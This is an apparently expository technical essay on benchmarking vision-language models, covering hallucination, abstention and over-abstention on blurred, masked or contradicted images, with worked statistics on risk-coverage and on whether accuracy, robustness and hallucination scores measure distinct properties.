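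## Measuring hallucination when visual evidence is degraded, missing or contradicted

When blur stops a model from answering correctly, the model may give a false answer or say that it can't read the image. Accuracy falls by the same amount in both cases, so a robustness test that records only right and wrong answers can't show whether damaged images make a model hallucinate. A hallucination test that uses only intact images can't show this either. Test designers therefore have to run each question on both the clean image and an altered one, and score every reply as correct, wrong or abstaining.

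### Three outcomes on two versions of an image

Suppose two invented models do equally well on 100 clean images. The designer then degrades the images, but people can still answer every question.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, clean | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Model X, degraded | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Model Y, degraded | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Both models retain 75% of their clean accuracy, so they get the same robustness score. But when model X fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 87.5% of the time, compared with 25% for model Y. Model X gives 20 more wrong answers than it did on clean images, with nothing to mark them as doubtful. Model Y gives 5 fewer, but leaves 25 more questions for a person to check.

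Let $c$, $w$ and $a$ be the shares of correct, wrong and abstaining replies. They add up to 1, so any change in the share of wrong answers is

$$\Delta w=-\Delta c-\Delta a$$

Model X's wrong answers rise by 20 points, exactly the accuracy it lost. Model Y loses the same accuracy but abstains 25 points more often, so its wrong answers fall by 5 points. If a test doesn't allow abstention, $\Delta a$ is zero and wrong answers rise by exactly the lost accuracy for every model. With short answers, damage can cause hallucination beyond the lost accuracy only if a model abstains less often on damaged images than on clean ones. But in a free description, a model can add several false claims without dropping any true ones.

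Model Y's extra abstentions aren't ideal either. People could still read these images, so model Y is over-abstaining, or declining questions it has the evidence to answer. If the change had removed the evidence, the same abstentions would have been correct. A model that abstains whenever a picture looks blurred would do perfectly on blurred pictures that are unreadable and terribly on those that are still readable. The test designer therefore needs some changes that remove the evidence and others that leave it readable, with similar-looking damage in both.

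### Blurred labels in scientific figures

SciFigBench, a benchmark by Oamen and colleagues, comes close to this design. They took 250 figures (99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts) from 187 research papers and made 443 altered copies, each with a single piece of text blurred. In 228 copies, nothing else in the figure revealed the blurred text. In the other 215, a reader could still work it out, for example by matching a legend entry to a colour or continuing the numbers along an axis. Most figures have one copy of each kind. GPT-4o proposed which text to blur, and people confirmed or replaced its choices.

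The researchers then asked about the blurred text without mentioning the blurring. GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed uncertainty, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was right. Separately, the eight models described the intact figures and answered 1,000 reasoning questions about them.

The description score starts from a checklist of 11 to 15 items, depending on the type of chart:

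$$\text{Score}=\max\left(0,\;100-\frac{100\,P}{5N}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of items and $P$ is the total penalty. Most major errors add 5 points to $P$, and most minor ones add 2. On a bar chart with 14 items, one major error lowers the score by about 7 points.

| Model | Description score | Reasoning | Expresses uncertainty about unrecoverable text | Correct when it answers about recoverable text | Resists false premises (0–1) | Resists false captions (0–1) |
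|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 78.4% | 8% | 59% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 81.0% | 71% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 48.5% | 19% | 34% | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 58.4% | 15% | 29% | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 51.0% | 7% | 22% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 40.6% | 7% | 24% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 27.2% | 8% | 14% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
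| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 8.6% | 5% | 15% | 0.21 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro perform almost equally on intact figures, but when text was unreadable, GPT-5.2 expressed uncertainty in 8% of cases and Gemini in 71%. GPT-5.2 also invented an answer in 96% of cases. That figure can't be compared directly with Gemini's 71%, because a reply such as "the label is blurred but appears to be X" counts as both uncertain and invented. At least 4% of GPT-5.2's replies must have been both.

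When models answered questions about unrecoverable text, they were right only 5% to 14% of the time, which supports the claim that most of that text could not be inferred. Gemini was right 66% of the time when it answered about recoverable text, so its caution about unreadable text did not come with poor inference. But that percentage excludes any abstentions, and without Gemini's abstention rate on recoverable text, we can't tell how much of its caution was over-abstention.

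The researchers also don't report asking the same targeted questions about the unblurred figures. The crossed design would require those replies to show how many of the false answers appeared only when the figures were blurred.

How often the models mentioned the unreadable text in the blurred figure also depended on how they had to respond. GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 23% of cases when writing an open description, but in only 8% when asked about it directly. Gemini mentioned it more often when asked directly (71%) than in an open description (59%). Oamen and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful pushes them to answer direct questions. This is plausible for GPT-5.2, but they didn't test it, and Gemini's result shows that direct questions don't have this effect on every model.

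### False premises and false captions

A false premise contradicts evidence that is still visible, unlike blurring, which removes it. Oamen and colleagues wrote three questions about each intact figure. One mentioned an element that the figure didn't contain, such as a benchmark line set at 20. Another stated a wrong value, such as about 20 errors for a method when the chart showed 14. The last asked for information the figure couldn't provide, such as statistical significance.

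Most models handled the last kind well, with six of the eight scoring 0.88 or higher. Questions about absent elements were the hardest for five models, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly worse on wrong values. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.94 on missing information, 0.76 on wrong values and 0.63 on absent elements. An overall score for resisting false premises would therefore depend heavily on how many questions of each kind were in the test.

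The prompt for the false-premise questions included an instruction to say clearly if something wasn't present in the figure. The prompt for blurred text did not. GPT-5.2 resisted 81% of the false premises but acknowledged only 8% of the unreadable labels, and part of that gap may come from the instruction. Running both sets of questions with and without the instruction would separate its effect from that of the visual evidence.

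GPT-4o altered the captions of 100 figures, keeping about 70% of the content true and making two or three claims false. The models being tested then described each figure after receiving it with its altered caption. A model's score is the share of false claims on which its description followed the image rather than the caption, excluding claims it never addressed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini tied at 0.89, so this test alone would not have shown the difference between them. Phi-4 Multimodal followed the caption almost every time.

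False captions did not always make descriptions worse overall. Llama 4 Maverick's description score rose from 82.0 with no caption to 84.8 with the altered one, presumably because the true parts of the caption helped more than the false parts hurt. Measuring only description quality would have shown an improvement, even though the model repeated as true about a quarter of the false claims it addressed.

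### What the judge missed

GPT-4o scored all the replies. Its scores for individual descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.58 with human scores. The agreement of 0.91 that Oamen and colleagues cite as validation is between human annotators on description scores.

GPT-4o, the judge, was especially poor at spotting hallucinations in descriptions. People found hallucinated content in 30 of the 120 descriptions they checked, and GPT-4o caught 2 of those 30. It also scored descriptions 15 points lower than people did on average, and GPT-5.2's descriptions 25.6 points lower. Scores can't exceed 100, so GPT-4o must have given GPT-5.2 an average of at most 74.4 on the 30 figures in the check, far below GPT-5.2's 91.6 across the whole benchmark. Either those figures were unusually hard or the scoring differed, and the paper doesn't explain which.

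Oamen and colleagues do not report having people check whether GPT-4o correctly labelled replies as uncertain or invented. Recognising the words "I can't read this label" is much easier than finding a false claim in a long description, and GPT-4o would have to be wrong very often to create the 63-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini. That gap is therefore probably real, but the smaller differences among the other six models are less certain. Checking 50 replies per model would have taken little time compared with the 600 hours spent on annotation.

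### Making answerable questions unanswerable

SciFigBench covers only three types of chart. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) presents a larger and more varied test called MM-AQA. Of its 2,079 questions, 1,137 are answerable and 942 are not. The test takes 553 questions from the science, medicine and engineering sections of MMMU and the other 1,526 from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

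The test used 22 changes to make questions unanswerable. Some changes hid document pages, covered at least 70% of an image with black rectangles, or erased numbers. Others left the image alone and rewrote the question to ask for something the image couldn't show. A program chose a change to suit each question, so the program would cover an image only if the answer depended on it.

Two VLMs then checked whether each changed question was unanswerable, and people decided when the two disagreed. In a sample of the questions that passed, human annotators confirmed 98% as unanswerable. However, an earlier step had discarded changed questions that a VLM answered with medium or high confidence. Some of those were probably still answerable, but the VLM may have hallucinated answers to others. Removing questions that trigger hallucinations would make the benchmark easier than real use.

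Madhusudhan and colleagues tested each model with an ordinary prompt and with a strong warning. In the warning, they told the model that wrong answers could have extreme consequences, that the user would be imprisoned for mistakes, and that it should say "I Don't Know" if unsure. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the warning led to over-abstention.

| Source and model | Answerable questions correct, ordinary → warning | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary → warning | Answerable questions declined after warning |
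|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% → 59.7% | 1.2% → 41.7% | 5% |
| MMMU: GPT-5 | 68.3% → 61.8% | 4.9% → 37.2% | 11% |
| MMMU: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0% → 47.3% | 4.0% → 18.2% | 2% |
| Documents: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.3% → 64.6% | 17.0% → 71.2% | 9% |
| Documents: GPT-5 | 62.9% → 61.2% | 2.0% → 53.5% | 7% |
| Documents: Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58.2% → 59.8% | 3.6% → 37.9% | 7% |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered almost every question. The warning made them decline far more of the unanswerable ones, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the others. The paper puts this loss at 1 to 5 points, but GPT-5 lost 6.5 points on MMMU, and Claude lost 7.3 when also prompted to reason step by step. The paper's claim that models still answered most of the unanswerable questions after the warning doesn't hold for Claude and GPT-5 on documents, where both declined more than half.

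The loss of accuracy also shows how well a model chose which questions to decline. On MMMU, the warning made GPT-5 decline about 29 more of the 300 answerable questions and give about 20 fewer correct answers. It had been getting 68% of these questions right, so declining 29 at random would have lost about as many correct answers. On documents, GPT-5 declined about 53 more answerable questions but lost only about 14 correct answers, compared with about 33 if it had declined at random. The warning therefore made GPT-5 usefully cautious on documents, but on answerable MMMU questions it only made GPT-5 answer fewer questions.

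### When abstaining is the wrong answer key

How often a model declined to answer unanswerable questions depended strongly on the change. The results below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

| Source | Change | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Question rewritten to ask for what the image can't show | 78.5% |
| MMMU | Question made ambiguous or contradictory | 45.8% |
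| MMMU | Image darkened, blurred or barred | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Parts of the image masked or cropped | 26.2% |
| Documents | Evidence hidden or blurred | 86.4% |
| Documents | Numbers or table columns corrupted | 71.4% |
| Documents | Question moved outside the document's scope | 64.8% |
| Documents | Contradictory note added | 37.6% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when the problem is obvious, such as a missing page, but try to recover an answer from damaged or conflicting evidence. Most of the results fit this conclusion, although some groups have only about 50 questions.

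Part of the pattern may come from the answer key, which treats abstention as the only correct response to every changed question. If a note contradicts an intact table, a careful reader might report the table's value and point out the conflict, which is arguably more useful than "I don't know". One rewritten engineering question says engineers may use either of two conventions. A good reply could give both results, but MM-AQA would count it as a failure to abstain.

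If a program replaces 42 with 57 and leaves no visible trace, the page now supports the answer 57. The change is evidence-replacing, and a model that reads 57 is faithful to the image. Madhusudhan and colleagues also erased random words, which may have made the damage visible on many pages. A designer should still separate numbers that a person can't read from numbers that have changed but remain readable.

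It would also help to know how often the answers to "unanswerable" questions matched the original answer key. A high rate on masked images would suggest that the mask left the evidence visible, or that the model could answer from the text alone, as models did when Asadi and colleagues withheld the image without saying so. A rate near chance would suggest that the model was inventing answers.

### Risk and coverage

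A single abstention rate describes a model at one level of caution. To compare models fairly, a designer can look at how their errors change as they answer fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{Coverage}=c+w,\qquad \text{Risk}=\frac{w}{c+w}$$

On the clean images in the earlier example, models X and Y both have a coverage of 95% and a risk of 16%. On degraded images, model X still answers 95% of the questions, but its risk rises to 37%. Model Y's coverage falls to 70%, but its risk stays about the same, at 14%, so the answers it does give are about as reliable as before.

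A risk–coverage curve shows this at every confidence threshold. The designer records the model's confidence in each answer, discards the answers below the threshold, and computes the risk of those that remain. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage. The risk falls as coverage shrinks if confidence tracks correctness, and stays flat if the two are unrelated.

Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated low-confidence answers as abstentions. Their published rates give four points on each curve when every answer to an unanswerable question is counted as wrong.

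| Ratings treated as abstentions | MMMU coverage | MMMU risk | Documents coverage | Documents risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 66% | 87% | 58% |
| 1 and 2 | 92% | 65% | 79% | 54% |
| 1 to 3 | 84% | 63% | 73% | 51% |
| 1 to 4 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 40% |

The risks are high mainly because almost half of the questions have no answer, so how much they fall as Claude discards answers is more informative. If Claude had discarded wrong answers before any correct ones, its risk at 55% coverage would have been about 40% on MMMU and 33% on documents, the lowest possible. Using its confidence ratings to choose which answers to discard brought the risk fairly close to that minimum on documents, but only about halfway there on MMMU. At the strictest threshold, Claude also discarded about a third of the answerable MMMU questions, and its accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 47.7%.

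These curves mix answerable and unanswerable questions. For the crossed design, the designer should use the same questions to draw one curve for clean images and one for each evidence-preserving change. If the degraded curve is much higher at equal coverage, the model's confidence has not fallen enough to reflect the damage. The designer should also choose any working threshold on separate questions and keep it fixed. Madhusudhan and colleagues picked their best thresholds on the test questions and acknowledge that the resulting scores are upper limits.

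### How much caution is worth

More caution can also reduce the number of questions a model answers correctly. Madhusudhan and colleagues also tried a system in which a second copy of the model checked each answer and could replace it with "I Don't Know". They told the checker that approving a wrong answer was worse than abstaining. Combined with the warning, this system raised Claude's abstention rate on unanswerable document questions from 71.2% to 94.3%. But it also declined about 45% of the answerable questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 64.6% to 45.4%.

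Whether that is a good exchange depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-k$. The average score is then

$$U=c-kw$$

On MM-AQA's mix of document questions, the system with the checker scores higher than Claude alone when $k$ is above about 0.54, meaning that a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. But 45% of those questions are unanswerable. If only 5% of an office's questions were unanswerable, the break-even value of $k$ would roughly double to 1.1, because the checker would reject many good answers and have few unanswerable questions to catch. A designer should publish results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so that readers can apply their own mix of questions and value of $k$.

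### Telling a model to abstain

The warning in MM-AQA is extreme, but milder instructions also have large effects. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested whether VLMs could spot anomalous inputs and handle inherently ambiguous images, two problems from image classification. Newer and larger models did better than earlier ones, but they still tended to follow the instruction to classify, and so gave confident answers about unclear or anomalous images. Telling models to abstain when uncertain made them much more reliable on natural images such as ImageNet's, and nearly perfect in several settings.

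The same approach did not work for classifying the shapes of galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to the model's lack of specialist knowledge. A model that can't tell which features distinguish two types of galaxy may also be unable to tell when an image doesn't show them. Good abstention on everyday photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model will abstain well on X-rays or satellite images, even with the same prompt.

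Instructions can also make a model refuse without making it better at detecting missing evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. It compared an instruction to refuse if the image lacked evidence, a general instruction to refuse questions that should not be answered, and an instruction to refuse only harmful requests. The first two raised the refusal rate by 18 to 45 percentage points in every comparison. The third changed it by −2 to +13 points, although none of the questions was harmful.

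The position of the instruction about missing evidence also mattered. Both InternVL3 models refused about 8 points more often when it came before the question, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 15 points more often when it came after. Moving the instruction changed whether a model answered or refused on 14% to 24% of the questions. The designer should fix the wording and position of any such instruction, use it on both clean and changed images, and also report results without it. Otherwise, a difference between two models may only reflect how well each one suits the prompt.

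Suresh and colleagues also sorted refusals by their stated reason, which would be useful for benchmark designers to copy. A reply that cites the missing evidence is stronger evidence of abstention than a refusal on safety grounds or one with no reason, though it doesn't prove that the model detected the gap. Suresh and colleagues separately recorded whether a reply contained both a refusal and an attempted answer, and found that training models to refuse can produce such mixed replies. MM-AQA instead searches replies for phrases that indicate abstention, so "I don't know exactly, but probably 42" could count as an abstention even though it includes an answer.

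### Mild damage and errors about relations

The tests so far mostly remove or contradict the evidence. It is harder to establish whether mild damage also causes hallucination, because people can still answer and the model loses accuracy at the same time. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied relation hallucination, which means false claims about how objects in a picture relate to each other, such as "the man is holding the cup" when he is only looking at it. They rotated pictures by 90 degrees or added mild noise, blur, pixelation or stronger colours. The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions from two benchmarks.

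| Model | R-Bench, upright | R-Bench, turned | MMRel, upright | MMRel, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.2% | 78.5% | 89.8% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.0% | 48.9% | 90.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7% | 72.7% | 64.0% | 30.5% |

Shin and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination and report no abstentions. By the equation above, hallucinations rise by exactly as much as accuracy falls, so their results can't show any effect on hallucination beyond the loss of accuracy.

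Like flipping, rotation can change the correct answer to a question about position. Claude's 30.5% on MMRel is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that rotation reversed many of the correct answers. The researchers argue that people mentally turn a picture upright, but they report no human answers.

A model can also score the same on altered images without being robust. DeepSeek-Janus 7B, one of five open models tested on R-Bench, scored exactly 64.66% on upright images and on images rotated in either direction. Identical scores on thousands of questions suggest that it gave the same answer to all of them.

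Turning the pictures back upright almost entirely restored GPT-5.1's accuracy. On a third benchmark, Reefknot, a small program detected and corrected the rotation. GPT-5.1 then answered 95.0% of multiple-choice questions about actions correctly and 73.8% of those about what the picture shows, compared with 95.4% and 74.1% on the original pictures. Mentioning the rotation in the prompt had little effect.

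Mild noise and blur did less harm than the paper suggests. It reports that GPT-5.1 lost 9 to 12 points on R-Bench, but these losses appear to be calculated from MMRel's clean score of 89.8%. Measured from R-Bench's own clean score of 80.2%, the changes range from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 2.1. On MMRel, the losses were 2.5 to 4.3 points. The largest clear effect was on Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about what the picture shows, where accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points. Accuracy on the corresponding yes/no questions fell by only about 2 to 3 points, so the measured effect depends on the answer format.

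### Does damage add false claims to descriptions?

Descriptions could show whether damaging a picture produces additional false claims, because the number of false claims in a description doesn't depend arithmetically on lost accuracy. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) added noise to pictures or masked parts of them, then tested LLaVA-1.6 on a small part of AMBER, which scores unsupported claims. As the damage increased, the model hallucinated more, and its internal vectors for different versions of the same picture grew further apart.

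Sarker and colleagues then tested whether making those vectors more stable would reduce hallucination. The first stage of their method, INFUSE, trains the model to give a picture a vector close to the average vector of 100 randomly masked versions of it. The same stage also trains the model to write replies that resemble corrected descriptions and differ from hallucinated ones. After this stage, LLaVA-1.6 hallucinated less at every level of damage.

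They also derive a limit on how much damage can change hallucination. If $z$ is the vector for one version of a picture, $\mu$ the average vector over all versions, and $L$ a constant for how sharply the model's output responds to changes in the vector, then

$$\big|\Pr(\text{hallucination}\mid z)-\Pr(\text{hallucination}\mid \mu)\big|\le L\,\lVert z-\mu\rVert$$

Keeping $z$ close to $\mu$ therefore keeps the hallucination rate steady, but possibly at a high level. A model that describes the same invented chair in every version of a picture satisfies the inequality. Sarker and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to support the claim that hallucination falls.

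On intact pictures, the first stage of training cut LLaVA-1.6's share of unsupported objects from 8.3% to 6.8%. Its coverage of the objects in the pictures barely changed, from 61.0% to 60.2%, so the model was not avoiding errors simply by mentioning less. After a second stage, which trained the model to match pictures with their descriptions, the unsupported share fell to 3.1% and coverage rose to 68.1%. Accuracy on a general question-answering test rose only from 80.2% to 81.0%. Training can evidently change hallucination substantially with little effect on ordinary accuracy. But the corrected descriptions may account for part of the improvement, so not all of it is evidence for stability.

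The curves for damaged pictures do not answer the original question, because Sarker and colleagues do not report accuracy or coverage under the same damage. Masking also lets a model get credit for guessing a hidden object that the labels still list. Oamen and colleagues' results for descriptions of tilted charts do not answer the question either, because their score combines omissions with false statements. A 15-degree tilt was the most harmful of their simple image changes and lowered that score by 19.4 points on average.

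To settle this, a designer could have a model describe each picture before and after damage that people have confirmed leaves the objects visible. The designer would then compare false claims at equal coverage, as with intact images, so that both sets of descriptions mention the same number of real objects. If the model still makes more false claims about the damaged pictures, the damage has added hallucinations that lost recognition alone does not explain.

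## Testing whether the three scores measure different properties

A benchmark can report separate scores for clean accuracy, robustness and hallucination resistance without measuring three different properties. If the models with the best clean accuracy also had the best robustness and hallucination resistance, a buyer would learn nothing new from the last two scores. A designer can test for this by comparing the scores across many models, or by training one model and seeing which of its scores change.

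### What would count as evidence

A low correlation between two scores suggests that they measure different properties only after the designer has accounted for noise, because random scores would also have a low correlation. Each score should also agree with other tests of the same property. If two robustness tests rank the models differently, their low correlation with clean accuracy may only mean that neither test measures anything stable. Training that changes one score but not the others is stronger evidence, because the comparison is between the same model before and after training.

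Two highly correlated scores can still measure different properties, just as height and weight are different properties even though taller people weigh more on average. Exceptions can also matter more to a buyer than the overall trend. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described intact figures about equally well but differed greatly in how often they acknowledged unreadable text. One well-measured pair like this shows that clean accuracy doesn't determine the other score, whatever the correlation across all models.

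The formulas for the scores should also have no terms in common. The fraction of correct answers that a model keeps when its inputs are altered is therefore a safer measure of robustness than the drop in accuracy, which is calculated from clean accuracy.

### Allowing for noise

Every score contains some luck, so some models would change rank if a designer tested them on a new set of similar questions. A score's reliability is the share of its variance across models that reflects real differences rather than luck. To estimate it, the designer can split the questions into two random halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation is $r$, the reliability of the full test is $2r/(1+r)$.

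Noise pulls correlations towards zero. If two scores have reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities gives an estimate of the true correlation. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. Suppose the two halves of a clean-accuracy test correlate at 0.90, which implies a reliability of 0.95 for the full test, and the halves of a robustness test correlate at 0.43, which implies a reliability of 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.6 between the two tests then corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.8. Without the correction, the scores would seem more distinct than they are.

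The effect could be even larger for hallucination tests. When Yan and colleagues negated POPE's questions, models' scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.36. If that were POPE's reliability, we would expect POPE to correlate at 0.58 with a clean-accuracy test of reliability 0.95, even if both tests measured the same property.

The formula assumes that the chance errors in the two scores are independent, which is not true if both scores come from the same questions. A lucky guess on a clean image raises clean accuracy, but the model will often get that question wrong once the image is blurred, which lowers the share of correct answers it keeps. The designer can avoid this by measuring clean accuracy on one half of the questions and robustness on the other. With few models, the formula can also give a correlation above 1, which means the estimates are too rough to use.

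### Comparing properties and formats

Two scores can also correlate because the tests use the same answer format. A model that is bad at choosing between lettered options will do badly on every multiple-choice test, whatever it is meant to measure. Psychologists check for this by measuring each property in at least two ways and putting all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The invented matrix below covers the three properties in two formats, multiple choice (MC) and free-form (FF). The bold figures are correlations between two tests of the same property.

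| | Accuracy, MC | Robustness, MC | Hallucination resistance, MC | Accuracy, FF | Robustness, FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, MC | 0.67 | | | | |
| Hallucination resistance, MC | 0.42 | 0.42 | | | |
| Accuracy, FF | **0.64** | 0.51 | 0.26 | | |
| Robustness, FF | 0.51 | **0.64** | 0.26 | 0.67 | |
| Hallucination resistance, FF | 0.26 | 0.26 | **0.64** | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The two tests of each property correlate reasonably well, at 0.64. The two hallucination tests also correlate more with each other than with any test of accuracy or robustness, so hallucination resistance looks like a separate property. Accuracy and robustness fail this check because they correlate at 0.67 when their tests share a format, which is more than the two accuracy tests correlate with each other.

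Sharing a format adds about 0.16 (0.67 − 0.51) to every correlation here. The designer can remove that effect by using only correlations between different formats and dividing them by the agreement between tests of the same property. This gives $0.51/0.64\approx0.8$ for accuracy and robustness, and $0.26/0.64\approx0.4$ for hallucination resistance and either of the others. With only multiple-choice tests, the designer could not have told how much of the 0.67 came from the format.

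### One factor or several

A designer can use factor analysis to find the smallest number of underlying factors that would reproduce the correlations between the scores. In the simplest model, each score depends on one common factor and a component unique to that score. A score's loading, $\lambda_i$, is its correlation with the common factor, and the correlation between scores $i$ and $j$ is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

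With the corrected correlations of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the squared loading of hallucination resistance is

$$\lambda_H^2=\frac{0.4\times0.4}{0.8}=0.2$$

and the same calculation gives 0.8 for accuracy and for robustness. One factor would therefore account for 80% of the variance in accuracy and robustness but only 20% in hallucination resistance.

Three correlations determine three loadings, so one factor reproduces these figures exactly, and this result can't test whether there is only one factor. The full matrix does allow a test. If there were only one factor, we could split any four scores into two pairs, multiply the correlations within each pair, and get the same product for all three possible splits. For the two accuracy scores and the two hallucination scores, the products are $0.64\times0.64=0.41$, $0.42\times0.42=0.18$ and $0.26\times0.26=0.07$. They differ widely, so one factor can't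 explain the matrix.

A factor only describes how scores vary together, so two scores can share one even if they measure different properties. For example, if the companies that train on the most images also train on the most examples of correctly declining to answer, accuracy and hallucination resistance will rise together across their models. A different company could still improve one without the other.

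### How many models the designer needs

VLM studies often compare about a dozen models. With 12 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be near zero or very high. A study would need about 70 independent models to narrow the interval to between 0.43 and 0.73. Factor analysis on a dozen models is even less reliable because it depends on many correlations.

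The models are rarely independent either. Three sizes of Qwen3-VL share most of their design and probably much of their training data, and different companies may use the same vision encoder. If 12 models came from four families and the models in each family behaved almost identically, the data would contain about as much information as data from four independent models. The interval for the same correlation would then run from −0.85 to 0.99.

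The choice of models also affects the result. Adding several old, weak models will usually raise the correlation, because they tend to do badly on everything. Testing only the latest models will usually lower it, because their clean scores are close together. A designer should therefore repeat the analysis with each model family left out in turn, and also run it on only the models a buyer would consider.

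### Why one cause might affect all three

We should expect the three scores to rise together because they all depend on how well the model extracts information from the image. Suppose the evidence for the right answer exceeds the evidence for the best wrong one by a margin $m$, and damage to the image shifts that margin by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then still picks the right answer with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $x$. This probability is 69% when the margin is half of $\sigma$ and 98% when it is twice $\sigma$.

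A better encoder could increase these margins on many questions at once. The model would then answer more questions correctly on clean images and keep more of those answers correct when the images are blurred. It would also separate present objects from absent ones more clearly, so it would make fewer false claims while correctly reporting the same share of present objects.

This argument does not cover how readily a model answers "yes" or abstains, because developers can change both through training without improving the encoder. A shared cause therefore explains robustness and the ability to tell present objects from absent ones better than it explains abstention.

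### Robustness on tasks that models have mastered

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give the strongest evidence that robustness follows from competence. They tested nine open language models on six text datasets, ranging from film reviews to be labelled positive or negative (IMDB) to graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They took 100 questions from each dataset and ran each one in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two settings for the randomness of the output, and three noise conditions (none, spaces replaced by characters such as tabs, or random text added at both ends).

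A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations. Across the combinations of model and dataset, average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness, and robustness rose by about 1.05 points for every point of accuracy. On IMDB, where all the models had accuracies of 95% to 97%, they were robust on 81% to 94% of questions.

The researchers argue that high accuracy alone doesn't explain this. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would answer only 48% of questions correctly in all 24 configurations. The models did much better than this baseline. But a model can beat it if its errors cluster on the same questions, as they did when Rosenfeld and colleagues made many small changes to the same pictures. A model with a fixed set of questions it can't answer would easily beat the baseline, regardless of why its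 answers to the rest were stable.

Accuracy and consistency are also partly related by definition. A model that answers every question correctly in every configuration must be perfectly consistent, so both scores are 100%. Below 100% accuracy, the scores can differ because a model can repeat the same wrong answer 24 times.

### Pooling easy and hard datasets

The figure of 92.4% comes from pooling easy datasets with hard ones. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA. In the published accuracies, about 87% of the variance is between datasets, and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The regression therefore mostly shows that models are less consistent on harder datasets.

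Pooling results from different datasets can mislead somebody choosing a model. In an invented example, three models have accuracies of 94%, 95% and 96% on an easy dataset, and robustness of 90%, 85% and 80%. On a hard dataset, they have accuracies of 44%, 45% and 46%, and robustness of 40%, 35% and 30%. The more accurate model is always less robust within each dataset, a correlation of −1, but pooling all six points gives a correlation of 0.98.

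In general, for accuracy $C$, robustness $R$ and dataset $D$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(C,R)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(C,R\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[C\mid D],\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid D]\big)$$

The first term describes differences between models on the same dataset, and the second describes differences between datasets. If the datasets vary enough in difficulty, the second term can be much larger than the first.

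Models with similar accuracy on the same dataset can differ sharply in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, chance is unlikely to explain that gap. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two models 6 points apart in accuracy were 40 points apart in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report these cases but consider such differences between models modest compared with the overall trend.

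They also analysed results from ToRR, an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, and found that performance and robustness correlated at 0.91 at the level of whole datasets. The same correlation can be checked within two of the datasets, using the published scores of 14 models. On the easier one, WikiTableQuestions, it is 0.98, which supports the competence view, but it falls to 0.73 without the three weakest models, all from Mistral.

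On the harder dataset, FinQA, the correlation is −0.11, mostly because of Llama 3.1 8B. That model answered only 4% of the questions correctly but had the highest robustness score, because ToRR measures how much a model's scores vary, and scores that are nearly always zero hardly vary. Without Llama, the correlation is 0.61, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3 still differ by one point in accuracy and eight in robustness.

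The study therefore supports the claim that small changes to the prompt usually matter less on tasks that models have almost mastered. Even on IMDB, though, at least 6% of reviews got different labels in different configurations. Because the claim is about tasks, it doesn't support choosing between two models by accuracy alone.

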